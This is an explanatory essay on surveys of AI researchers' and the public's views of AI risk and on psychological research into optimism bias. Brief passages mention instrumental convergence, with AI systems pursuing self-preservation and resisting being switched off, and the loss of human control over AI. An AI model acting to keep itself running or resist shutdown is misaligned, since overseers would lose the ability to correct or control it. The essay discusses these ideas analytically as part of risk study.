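O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) ran what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online, and they analysed 4,260 responses. They took some questions from polls of the British public so they could compare the two groups. The public's answers in this table come from a 2023 poll by Britain's Office for National Statistics.

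| | AI researchers | UK public |
|---|---|---|
| The benefits outweigh or balance the risks | 87% | 57% |
| The risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | under 1% | 36% |

The other 4% of researchers and 15% of the public chose neither of the first two answers. Among those who chose one of them, 9% of researchers and 33% of the public thought the risks were greater, so undecided people don't explain the gap.

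But a question about the balance of risks and benefits is a poor measure of how people see the risks. Suppose an AI researcher and a plumber both rate the risks of AI at 5 out of 10, but the researcher rates the benefits at 8 and the plumber rates them at 3. The researcher will tell a pollster that the benefits are greater, and the plumber will say the risks are, even though they agree about the risks. More than a third of the British public thought AI could do nothing good for people's lives, and for them even a small risk would outweigh the benefits.

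AI researchers and the public gave similar answers when asked to choose from a list of harms. Both most often picked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact. Both groups therefore worry about the same kinds of harm, but they may not think these harms equally likely or equally bad. A researcher who picks "cybercrime" could have a milder problem in mind than a member of the public who picks it.

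The comparison with the British public is rough in other ways too. The researchers worked in 92 countries, although O'Donovan and colleagues found that those in Britain did not differ much from the rest. Of the researchers, 81% were men and 71% had doctorates, far higher shares than among the British public. Biologists or chemists with doctorates would make a fairer comparison group. O'Donovan and colleagues also note that the public saw more risk and less benefit than scientists did in earlier technologies, so AI researchers' optimism may have little to do with AI itself.

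O'Donovan and colleagues think their results support an idea from the sociology of science that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that people who work on a technology are less certain about it than people one step removed. That may be true of investors or journalists, but it doesn't fit the public, who are even further removed and the least enchanted. The public didn't seem more certain either. When asked what data AI companies should be allowed to train their models on, 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers.

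### Hopeful and worried at once

People who expect a lot of good from AI may also expect a lot of harm. Bao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and statistically sorted them, along with members of the public, into five types by the risks and benefits they saw. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary, the largest group of scientists, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Scientists were also more often simply positive about AI (20.6% against 4.4%) and less often sceptical (9.5% against 25.3%).

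AI scientists were nearly five times as likely as the public to be in the positive group, which gives Suleyman's charge some support. But about twice as many scientists were in the group that saw great danger as well as great promise. If scientists were in denial about the dangers, one would expect most of them to be in the positive group.

The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts and found that 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the American public. But the experts, like the public, wanted more regulation, which suggests that they did not think AI was harmless.

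The UCL survey also shows that hope and fear can go together. About half of its respondents (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task, is inevitable. Those who agreed were more likely than those who disagreed to give existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), and also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. These figures are for whole groups, so the people who feared extinction may not have been the ones who wanted speed, and the combination isn't necessarily reckless. Those who disagreed worried much more about hype, which 10% of them named, against 2% of those who agreed. People who think AI is overrated have a reason not to fear extinction other than an aversion to bad news.

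About four in ten of the researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% were in favour, according to Tech Brew (2025), which covered the survey's first results. Two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their systems' real-world effects.

### Company researchers and university researchers

In the UCL survey, researchers who worked in firms agreed more often than other researchers that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. Of the survey's results, this one comes closest to testing whether developers play down the risks.

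They may be right about the public. A company engineer who has watched a model fail at simple tasks all week might think that films have made people too afraid of AI. The firms' researchers were more likely than those at universities to say that hype was their main worry (7% against 4%), which suggests that some of them were calm because they thought AI less powerful than other people did. They were also slightly more likely to name job losses (9% against 7%).

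Karanam, who did most of the work sorting answers for the UCL team, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about 3% of company researchers and about 3% of academics named extinction as their main worry. So few people named it that the industry figure probably rests on about thirty answers, and a modest difference between the groups could easily have gone unnoticed.

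If self-interest made company researchers complacent, we would expect them to worry least about harms their employers cause or profit from. The answers about environmental damage offer slight support for this, since about 2% of university researchers named it as their main worry and almost no company researchers did. The answers about training data point the other way. AI companies save a great deal of money by using text and images without asking, yet 43% of industry researchers thought companies should need the creator's explicit permission, close to the 47% of academics who agreed.

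But most of the industry researchers in this survey probably had no such interest. A researcher at a bank or a car maker counted as industry, and would lose little if OpenAI had to pay novelists. O'Donovan and colleagues did not report separate results for frontier developers.

In 2025, Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people about AI that improves itself. The interviewees came from the frontier developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and from universities such as Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley. In his newsletter, The Attack Surface, Field writes that 20 of the 25 ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This result is less striking because the academics were chosen for having published work on the subject at a leading conference, so they already took it more seriously than most of their colleagues. Even so, Field found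 more scepticism in the universities than in the companies.

Academics may hold back from warning about risks for professional reasons. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes academic AI researchers as more cautious about speculating on the future. He also argues that nobody has even a clear framework for predicting how recursive self-improvement will turn out. A professor who agrees with him may decline to call it an urgent risk and still not believe it is safe. Researchers at frontier developers have a harder time treating the question as idle speculation, because their employers plan to build such systems.

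The interviews therefore suggest that frontier staff are, if anything, more worried than academics about this particular danger. That counts against the idea that AI builders avoid thinking about it. It fits at least as well with the suspicion that builders exaggerate, because people who expect their own systems to transform the world will naturally think those systems are dangerous.

### One worry or one probability

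The UCL team reported that only 3% of AI researchers are most worried about existential risk. Newspapers had earlier reported that AI researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The first finding makes the fear of extinction seem much less common than the second does, but both can be true of the same people, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry more about other risks.

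The 5% comes from a survey of 2,778 researchers that AI Impacts ran in October 2023, which is old for such a fast-moving field. One version of its question asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 1,321 people answered that version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

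A mean so far above the median shows that a minority gave very high answers. If four fifths of the researchers had answered 5% and the rest 61%, the results would have come out the same:

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 61% = 16.2%

O'Donovan and colleagues instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance and mass unemployment a 60% chance may well answer unemployment, because it is likely and close. If every AI researcher thought like this, none would name extinction, even though all of them gave it a 5% chance. So if few researchers name a risk as their main worry, that is weak evidence that they consider it unlikely.

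The 3% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. They used 51 categories, and several of them are close neighbours of existential risk:

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Unspecified fears about safety | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

These total at most 12%, and somewhat less if some answers belonged to more than one category. Not everyone in these categories feared a catastrophe, and one answer under "advanced AI" only called AGI the most interesting worry. But the AI Impacts question explicitly covered the permanent disempowerment of humanity, which the UCL team counted separately. The team combined malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use into one cluster of nearly 25%, and wrote that extinction was not among the top ten concerns. If they had also combined the worries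 about powerful AI, the resulting cluster could have been larger than any single item on their list. Misuse in the broad sense would still have been about twice as common, so their main point holds, but the contrast is weaker.

AI Impacts also has critics. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take its survey, to which it had invited about 20,000 researchers. He explained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he thought many of the questions were written from the point of view of people who already fear extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues say that the survey was "framed in ways that undermine the value of its findings". They object that it treated researchers as if they could foresee the future, and that asking researchers for a probability hides how uncertain and divided they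 are. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

Katja Grace, who led the survey, defends it by saying that people want to know what AI researchers think about these matters. That is a fair reason to ask, but it does not justify the way the questions were worded. A stronger defence is that Grace and her colleagues tried several wordings and published the results of each, so readers can see how much the wording matters.

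The wording of the question matters a lot. Some respondents got a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. That can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way, yet the median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broader question. Perhaps mentioning a loss of control gave people something definite to picture. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also lists framing effects among the known weaknesses of such surveys. In 2023, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when Grace and her colleagues asked about every occupation instead, the date moved to 2116.

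Rewording the question doubled the estimate, so the answers aren't careful estimates, and nobody should base a policy on the difference between 5% and 10%. Dismissing the answers altogether would be equally wrong, because under either wording at least half of the researchers put the chance at 5% or more, when they could have answered 0% or one in a million.

### Arguments that researchers haven't heard

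A researcher's estimate of the risks is worth less if the researcher doesn't know the main reasons for worrying. In an earlier survey of 111 AI experts, Field found that 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. Russell's argument about the off switch relies on this idea.

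The experts who were least concerned were also the least familiar with concepts like this. That fits Krueger's account, in which the field dismissed the arguments without learning them, and it is some evidence against the claim that insiders are calm because they know more.

The link could also run the other way, because people who are already worried seek out reading about AI safety and pick up its vocabulary. People can grasp the idea without knowing the term. Many engineers must have wondered whether a machine would resist being turned off, even if they didn't know that philosophers had a name for this. An easy test would be to explain the arguments to a random half of a group of researchers and then ask the whole group about the risks. If the half who heard the arguments were more worried than the rest, ignorance would explain some of the calm. If they understood the arguments but were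 no more worried, either the arguments are weak or something else is keeping them calm.

### Outside experts and the public

People who are used to judging dangers but have no stake in AI research would be a better comparison than the general public. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) comes close, with answers from 111 national security practitioners, including former US under secretaries and retired senior officers. A third expected AI to be beyond human control within ten years, and 40% thought there was at least a 5% chance that it would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people by 2050. According to the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most judged the risk of an AI catastrophe to be at or above the level they would tolerate for American leadership in AI.

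The AI researchers don't look complacent compared with the respondents to the security survey. At least half of the researchers surveyed in 2023 put the chance of something much worse than 10 million deaths at 5% or more. Their question had no deadline, which could have raised their estimates, but they also answered three years earlier, when AI was far weaker. Neither group is a neutral sample. The security survey had only 111 respondents and was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

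Experts can give far more alarming answers when asked about several kinds of catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's responses. In late 2025, 272 AI experts from around the world rated 24 risks. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at more than 10% for 18 of the risks if little changed. Five risks, including cyberattacks and the concentration of power, stayed above 10% even with practical safety measures in place.

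"Catastrophic" had a fairly low threshold here, since it included any financial loss of more than $100 billion. Hurricane Katrina cost more than that. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%

The risks aren't independent, because a single large cyberattack could count under several headings, so the experts' answers imply a lower figure than a calculation that assumes independence. The answers are still strikingly gloomy for people in the field, and anyone will be able to check them by the end of 2030. The experts thought governments and the developers of general-purpose AI bore the most responsibility for dealing with the risks.

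The public has been asked about AI more recently than most researchers have. In October 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten thought it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. A month earlier, about two thirds of respondents in another American poll saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026).

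That poll appeared about a week after Jacob Coxon's public warning. Ordinary people can't inspect a frontier model, so they must have learned much of what they fear, directly or through the news, from people who build AI or used to. Their opinion therefore partly reflects the developers' own warnings, which makes it a poor independent standard for judging whether developers worry enough. Public opinion is also mixed. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes Americans as hopeful about AI's contribution to science and worried about jobs, and says they want to slow its development but not stop it.

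AI researchers may have been moving in the same direction. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Comparing this with the four in ten who opposed maximum speed in 2024 is not enough to show that researchers have changed their minds, because someone can oppose going as fast as possible without wanting to slow down. The new figure also combines "slow" with "stop", so it could consist almost entirely of people who want a slightly slower pace.

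### The people who didn't reply

Most of the researchers who received these surveys ignored them.

| Survey | Invited | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 99,516 | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | about 20,000 | 2,778 | 14% |
| Field and colleagues' interviews, 2025 | 182 | 25 | 14% |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. After they excluded about a thousand completed responses, they had answers from 4.3% of the people they emailed. Bao and colleagues had a response rate of 8%.

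A low response rate biases a survey's estimate of concern if worried researchers are more or less likely to reply than others. Suppose that 20% of AI researchers are very worried. If 15% of the very worried reply and 5% of the others do, the very worried will make up 43% of the sample. If 3% of the very worried reply and 6% of the others do, they will make up 11%. A researcher might reply because the subject seems urgent, or might delete the email because the questions sound hysterical, as Dietterich thought some of them did.

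Some results could survive a good deal of this. Among the UCL respondents, 9% thought that the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, compared with 28% of the British public. If researchers who think so are *r* times as likely to reply as the others, then

odds in the sample = *r* × true odds

In the sample, the odds that a researcher views AI negatively are 9 to 91, or about 0.10. If AI researchers as a whole were as negative as the public, the odds would be 28 to 72, or about 0.39. For non-response to explain the entire gap, researchers with a negative view would have to be only about a quarter as likely as others to answer the survey (*r* ≈ 0.25). That is hard to believe, since people usually like to air their complaints. AI researchers almost certainly see a better balance of benefits and risks than the public does.

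The 5% median for extinction depends more on who replied to the survey. If researchers who put the chance at 5% or more were twice as likely to reply as their colleagues, only a third of all researchers would hold that view. That would still be a lot of people, but the true median would be below 5%.

The audience at the Harvard lecture shows how much self-selection can affect survey results. Before the talk, they answered almost the same question as the AI Impacts respondents, and their average answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% in the AI Impacts survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend. The lecture question was also worded slightly differently and had people choose a range instead of entering a number, and AI had improved a great deal in the two years between the surveys.

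### What a gap between groups can show

Even a perfect survey would only show that researchers and other people disagree. The researchers could be more hopeful because they know more, because they have more to gain, or because hopeful people are more likely to become AI researchers.

The last explanation probably accounts for much of the gap over benefits. Few people would spend five years on a doctorate in a technology they thought would never benefit anyone, which helps explain why fewer than 1% of AI researchers held that opinion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. But this optimism is about how powerful AI will become, and people who expect more powerful AI may also fear it more.

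Knowledge must also explain some of the difference. AI researchers know of uses in medicine or science that most people have never heard of, and they can tell which news stories are nonsense. But knowing how to build a system doesn't make them experts on unemployment or war, which an economist or a general may judge better. The security practitioners were not noticeably less worried than the AI researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in all sectors tended to think computer scientists were the best people to understand the risks of AI, though computer scientists could be expected to favor their own field.

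This evidence gives the least support to self-interest as an explanation, but the surveys have barely tested it. The people with the most to gain are the executives and senior staff of frontier developers, who own shares in the companies. No survey has put the same questions to a proper sample of them and to equally well-informed outsiders. If Suleyman's theory is right, the insiders would give lower estimates of the risks. Samuel Marks, who says that concern at Anthropic rises with seniority, would presumably predict the opposite, at least for Anthropic.

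Comparing engineers at different AI companies might reveal more than comparing insiders with the public. A pollster could run an anonymous survey asking engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic to rate the danger from both companies' next models. The two groups have similar training, knowledge and amounts of money at stake, which would rule out most of the usual explanations for a disagreement. If each group rated its own company's model as safer, at least one group would be wrong. Because each group might know its own company's precautions better, the pollster would have to describe both companies' precautions to everyone before asking.

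## What psychology experiments show about optimism bias

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) is the latest study to find that people who work on AI are more hopeful about it than the public, but opinion surveys can't show whether AI workers are avoiding bad news. Psychologists have studied that habit for more than forty years, mostly by asking students and other volunteers about misfortunes such as illness and robbery. Their experiments make it fairly likely that people accept bad news about their own lives more slowly than good news, although some critics think the finding is a statistical illusion. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on the people who build frontier AI models.

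### A questionnaire about pessimism aversion

*On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025), by Christian Montag and colleagues, is the one direct attempt to measure Suleyman's idea. It introduces a scale for "AI pessimism aversion", which they describe as an overly optimistic view of AI's benefits that neglects its potential dangers. They gave the scale to an international sample of 543 people, along with questions about their personalities and attitudes to AI.

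Scores on the scale overlapped strongly with people's answers to single questions about how positive or negative they felt about AI, so the scale may mostly measure whether someone likes AI. Liking or disliking AI doesn't show how carefully someone has considered its dangers.

Montag and colleagues also asked about "locus of control", the degree to which people feel that they steer their own lives. People with a stronger sense of control had more positive attitudes to AI, and in the statistical model AI pessimism aversion accounted for part of that link. People who feel in control may play down the dangers and therefore come to like AI. But if the pessimism aversion scale largely measures liking for AI, it would help to predict positive attitudes anyway. The order could also be reversed, since people who already enjoy using AI may see less reason to dwell on its dangers.

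The third result surprised the researchers. They expected people who dislike taking risks to score lower, because the future of AI is uncertain, but the two traits seemed more or less independent. Pessimism aversion may be distinct from a taste for risk, or people who are careful with their own money and health may not think of AI as a risk they are personally taking.

The larger problem is that the scale has no standard for how much optimism is too much. The definition includes "overly optimistic," but a questionnaire about opinions can't show that optimism is excessive without an independent measure of the danger. An engineer who has read every test result and concluded that the risk is small could get the same score as one who avoids the subject.

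Montag has continued to study attitudes to AI, and *Revisiting associations between personality and attitudes towards AI* (Montag, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) compares Germany and Singapore. But no published study appears to have given the pessimism aversion scale to AI professionals. High scores in such a study would mainly confirm that people who build AI tend to like it.

### Luckier than average

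Earlier researchers did try to show that people are mistaken. In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students how their own chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates' chances. On the whole, they thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. The students' chances can't, on average, be better than the class average, so the group looked too optimistic, though nobody could tell which students were wrong.

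*Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (2011), a critique by Harris and Hahn that borrows Weinstein's title, argues that unbiased people can produce the same results, as in the earlier lung cancer example. Everyone in that example knew their own future, but partial knowledge has a similar effect. Suppose that 20 people in 100 are smokers with a 21% risk of a disease and the other 80 are non-smokers with a 1% risk. The average risk is 5%, so the 80 non-smokers are right to say that their own risk is below average.

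If everyone could state the exact difference, the answers would average zero, because each smoker is 16 points above the average and each non-smoker is 4 points below it. But if they have to use the scale from −3 to +3, and smokers answer +3 and non-smokers −1, the average answer is −0.2, and the group looks optimistic.

If this objection is right, an unbiased group should look pessimistic about rare *good* events, such as winning a large prize, because most people are also right to think that their chance of one is below average. In line with this, Kruger (2004) found in *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)* that people tended to rate themselves likelier than average to experience common events and less likely to experience rare ones, whether the events were good or bad. Kruger's explanation is psychological rather than statistical, namely that people think about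 their own chances and forget that the same reasoning applies to everyone else. On either account, Weinstein's students may have looked optimistic without any wish to avoid bad news.

This sort of optimism can't apply to human extinction, because nobody is safer than average from an event that kills everyone. But it could still distort how AI companies compare themselves with one another. When managers consider whether their own company is more likely than its rivals to cause a disaster, they are judging a rare event and thinking mostly about their own company. If Kruger is right, they will tend to say it is less likely, even if they aren't trying to flatter it. That belief can persuade a worried company that the world is safer if it keeps competing.

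### How people revise their estimates

*How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (Sharot, Korn and Dolan, 2011) made optimism bias famous with a different kind of experiment, which studied how people change their minds. Participants estimated the chance that an unpleasant event, such as a robbery, would ever happen to them, then saw how common the event is among similar people. After doing this for 80 events, they went through the list again and gave new estimates.

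The experimenters' figure counts as good news if it is lower than the participant's first estimate, and as bad news if it is higher. The "update" is how far the second estimate moves towards that figure. For example, one person might put the risk of robbery at 40%, learn that the average is 30%, and come down to 31%. Another might start at 20%, learn the same average, and go up only to 24%. Both were wrong by ten points, but the first moved by nine and the second by four.

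In a small study by Sharot and colleagues, 15 of 19 participants (about 79%) updated their beliefs more after good news than after bad. The researchers also scanned participants' brains and linked the asymmetry to a relative failure to register errors that should have made them less optimistic.

The same asymmetry in how AI developers respond to safety tests would be a sign of bias whatever the true risk is.

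### Could a rational person do the same?

In *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) argue that the task is unsound. They ran five experiments, analysed them in several ways and found no evidence of optimistic updating. One of their objections is that experimenters can mistake good news for bad. A woman who lives in a quiet street might put her own risk of robbery at 10% and the average at 40%. Learning that the average is really 30% is good news for her, and she should lower her own estimate to about 7%. But the original method compares the 30% with her 10%, classifies it as bad news and records her lower estimate as a change in the wrong direction.

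The obvious remedy is to ask people what they think the average is, and to classify the news by that. But another difficulty remains. A rational person combines the average risk with whatever they know about themselves:

odds for me = odds for the average person × likelihood ratio

Here the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is below 1 if what a person knows about themselves suggests they are safer than average, and above 1 if it suggests they are in more danger. The table shows what happens when two rational people learn that the average is 30%. One had thought the average was 40%, and the other had thought it was 20%.

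| Likelihood ratio | Good news (expected 40%) | Bad news (expected 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25.0% to 17.6%, down 7.4 | 11.1% to 17.6%, up 6.5 |
| 1 | 40% to 30%, down 10 | 20% to 30%, up 10 |
| 2 | 57.1% to 46.2%, down 11.0 | 33.3% to 46.2%, up 12.8 |

In the top row, both people reason perfectly, but the good news causes the larger change, which an experimenter could easily mistake for optimism. In the bottom row, equally good reasoning looks like pessimism.

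Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, replied to both objections. Two earlier experiments had asked participants to estimate the average risk as well as their own, and the bias remained after reclassification because only a few answers had been in the wrong group. Shah and colleagues had simulated people whose likelihood ratios averaged 0.70, which produces false optimism. Garrett and Sharot calculated the ratios of real participants and got an average of 1.12, too close to 1 to explain the bias. Another research group's data gave 1.55, at which a rational person would look slightly pessimistic. When they compared 32 participants with an ideal reasoner, the participants departed further from it after bad news than after good.

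The two sides also disagreed about pleasant events. Shah and colleagues found that people updated their estimates more after *bad* news about such events, which is hard to explain as wishful thinking. Garrett and Sharot attribute this result to the choice of events. Nearly everyone already expects to experience some of them, such as going to a friend's birthday party at some point in their life, so there is hardly any room to raise the estimate. Shah and colleagues had also made up their statistics for pleasant events, and participants may have suspected this.

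A subtler fault was that most of the events had low average rates. People can overestimate the rate of a rare event by 60 or 70 percentage points but underestimate it by only a few. Those who guess too high therefore have more to correct, and the true rate is good news for them if the event is unpleasant and bad news if it is pleasant. Garrett and Sharot simulated 1,000 experiments in which people guessed at random, and the critics' list of events produced this reversal every time. The critics were right to worry about the method, because the same flaw could create false optimism in any study of rare misfortunes that doesn't correct for it.

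Garrett and Sharot then ran an experiment designed to avoid these faults. They asked 227 Americans in their twenties which of 100 everyday events had happened to them in the past month, and chose 54 events with rates centred on 50%. Another 142 people estimated their own chances of experiencing each event in the coming month, saw the actual rates and estimated again. For unpleasant events, they changed their estimates by an average of 10.66 points after good news and 6.62 after bad. For pleasant events, the averages were 8.71 after good news and 7.79 after bad, a much smaller difference but still statistically significant.

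This is good evidence for an asymmetry about unpleasant events, but mainly in people without signs of depression. Garrett and Sharot recruited 200 people and excluded 56 whose answers suggested possible depression, as researchers using this task have often done. Those excluded were more than a quarter of the sample and may have been the least inclined to optimism.

### Other doubts about the updating task

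Anyone who gives an unusually high estimate the first time will probably give a lower one the second time, even without learning anything. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it could look like a response to good news. *The need to control for regression to the mean* describes an experiment in which 15 people made their estimates twice, half an hour apart, without seeing any statistics in between. Their estimates still seemed to move more when the statistics they hadn't seen would have been good news. The result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.061), and 15 people is very few, but it is a good reason to include a group that gets no information.

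Researchers have also tested whether people update asymmetrically about neutral events, which they neither want nor fear. Wishful thinking couldn't explain such an asymmetry. Burton and colleagues reported one in 2022, but *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* describes a failed attempt to repeat their result, and that failure favours Sharot's side.

Findings on pleasant events are mixed. *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* cites one study that found optimism about them, one that found pessimism and one that found neither. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* finds that people are widely "conservative", meaning they change their minds less than the evidence warrants. A conservative AI engineer would be slow to update an estimate of the danger, which is hard to distinguish from optimism when the evidence is getting steadily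 worse.

On balance, the asymmetry about unpleasant personal events is probably real. In Garrett and Sharot's new experiment, people changed their estimates about 1.6 times as much after good news as after bad, a difference that could matter a good deal if it accumulated. Suppose an engineer puts a risk at 10% and then sees ten reassuring and ten alarming results. If each result should move the estimate by one point, the estimate should end at 10%. But if the engineer lowers it by 1.6 points after each reassuring result and raises it by 1 point after each alarming one, the estimate ends at 4%. It is unknown whether the bias accumulates this way over years of work.

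### People with something to gain

Most of the volunteers in these experiments had little at stake, whereas AI developers may have their careers and fortunes at stake. Entrepreneurs are a closer match. In *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (1988), Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg surveyed 2,994 new business owners. Of these, 81% put their odds of success at 7 in 10 or better, and 33% put them at 10 in 10. They were less hopeful about other businesses like their own, and the poorly prepared were about as confident as the well prepared.

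Since a large share of new businesses close within a few years, many of the owners who felt certain of success must have been wrong. But the survey can't show that having a stake made them overconfident. Optimists are more likely to start a business, and people who have just put their savings into one may not want to give a stranger low odds of success. The owners were also judging whether their companies would prosper, not whether their products were dangerous. The closest parallel in an AI founder is probably confidence that the company's own safety measures will work.

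An experimenter has to assign stakes at random to find out whether they change people's judgement. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Babcock and Loewenstein describe experiments that did this. Students all read the same file from a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a car driver for $100,000. Each student played the motorcyclist or the driver, predicted what the judge had awarded, and then tried to negotiate a settlement with a student on the other side. Although students could earn a bonus for an accurate prediction, those who played the motorcyclist predicted awards about $14,500 higher, on average, than those who played the driver.

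In another version, 28% of pairs failed to settle when students learned their roles before reading the file, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards. It seems that students who already had a side read the evidence in its favor, and that those without one read it more fairly. The experimenters assigned roles at random, so selection can't explain the difference. Of these experiments, this one should worry AI companies most, because their engineers know which side they are on before they see any test results. It also suggests an easy remedy. When the experimenters asked students to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating, failures to settle fell from 35% to 4%.

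Higher stakes don't always make people more hopeful. For *Bracing for Loss* (2000), Shepperd, Findley-Klein and colleagues told students that, because of a billing error, some of them would receive an extra bill from their university. Students who were short of money consistently expected to get the bill, while better-off students did not. People sometimes prepare for news that would hurt them by predicting the worst. However, the students had nothing to gain by believing they were safe, because their beliefs couldn't change who got the bill, whereas a developer who believes a model is safe can go on to release it.

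*Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a review of earlier research, cites a study in which people in technical roles were more optimistic than managers when estimating web development work. If that holds for AI, the people who know a system best may be too hopeful about how soon they can fix it. Another study in the review found that software practitioners judge concrete, near-term risks more accurately than abstract, distant ones. This suggests that AI developers may judge the risk of a bug in next week's release more accurately than the risk of losing control of a system in ten years, though they could overestimate the distant risk as well as underestimate it.

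### Leaving the question unasked

Everyone in the updating experiments had to look at the statistics. Outside the laboratory, people can often avoid unwelcome information, and some do so even when it concerns harm to someone else. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang gave volunteers a choice between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 for each. When volunteers could see all the payments, 74% chose the equal split. Other volunteers could see only their own payments and didn't know whether the $6 option would be bad or good for the stranger. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% didn't.

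These groups were small (19 and 32 decision-makers), but later research has produced similar results. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 22 papers with 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Some may have been inattentive or uninterested, while others seem to have wanted the money without having to think of themselves as selfish.

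An AI company can be in a similar position. Its managers know what a release would earn, and they can learn more about the possible harm to outsiders by ordering another test. The experiments make it plausible that some managers would rather not order it. But the volunteers were anonymous, played once and faced no consequences for their ignorance. A company may have safety staff whose job is to ask about such harm, and if something goes wrong, a court or a journalist may ask why it didn't run the test.

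### From robbery to extinction

The updating experiments mostly concern a person's own life, whereas a disaster caused by AI would affect many people at once, and this difference seems to matter. Garrett and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias*, asked people how likely they were to suffer various misfortunes and how common those misfortunes are in the population. Updates were lopsided in both cases, but people's prior beliefs could explain the asymmetry for the population. Only the bias about the self held up under different definitions of good news. This is a significant limit on the bias, since Sharot is its best-known defender.

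None of the experiments can settle whether optimism bias about personal risks extends to human extinction. Extinction is a risk to the whole population, but an engineer estimating it would die too, so the bias may apply. People may also think about extinction as abstractly as they think about national crime rates, in which case it may not.

The task also can't be used directly on extinction, because it depends on telling people the correct figure, and nobody has one. Participants can look up how common robbery is and may know someone who has been robbed. An engineer thinking about a loss of control over AI has only arguments and test results, and has to decide how much weight to give each. That leaves more room for both wishful thinking and honest disagreement.

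Even if the bias carries over, it may explain only a small part of what AI researchers believe. The middle half of the AI experts' extinction estimates in the 2022 forecasting tournament covered a nearly fiftyfold range. A tendency to revise beliefs 1.6 times as far after good news as after bad would have to build up for a long time to produce differences that large.

*Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) lists optimism among the biases that affect programmers who use AI assistants. For example, they may give an assistant vague instructions because they overestimate its ability to work out what they mean. But trusting a coding assistant too much is very different from misjudging whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon.

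### How to test AI developers

A better test would borrow from the lawsuit experiment and use a question whose answer is known. Researchers could take an older AI model that outsiders have since examined thoroughly, hide its name and give engineers at several frontier developers a file of its early test results. The engineers would estimate the chance that the model later failed a particular safety test and earn money for accuracy. They would also receive a bonus if a panel that read their assessments approved the model for release. Half, chosen at random, would learn about the bonus before reading the file, and the other half only after giving all their estimates.

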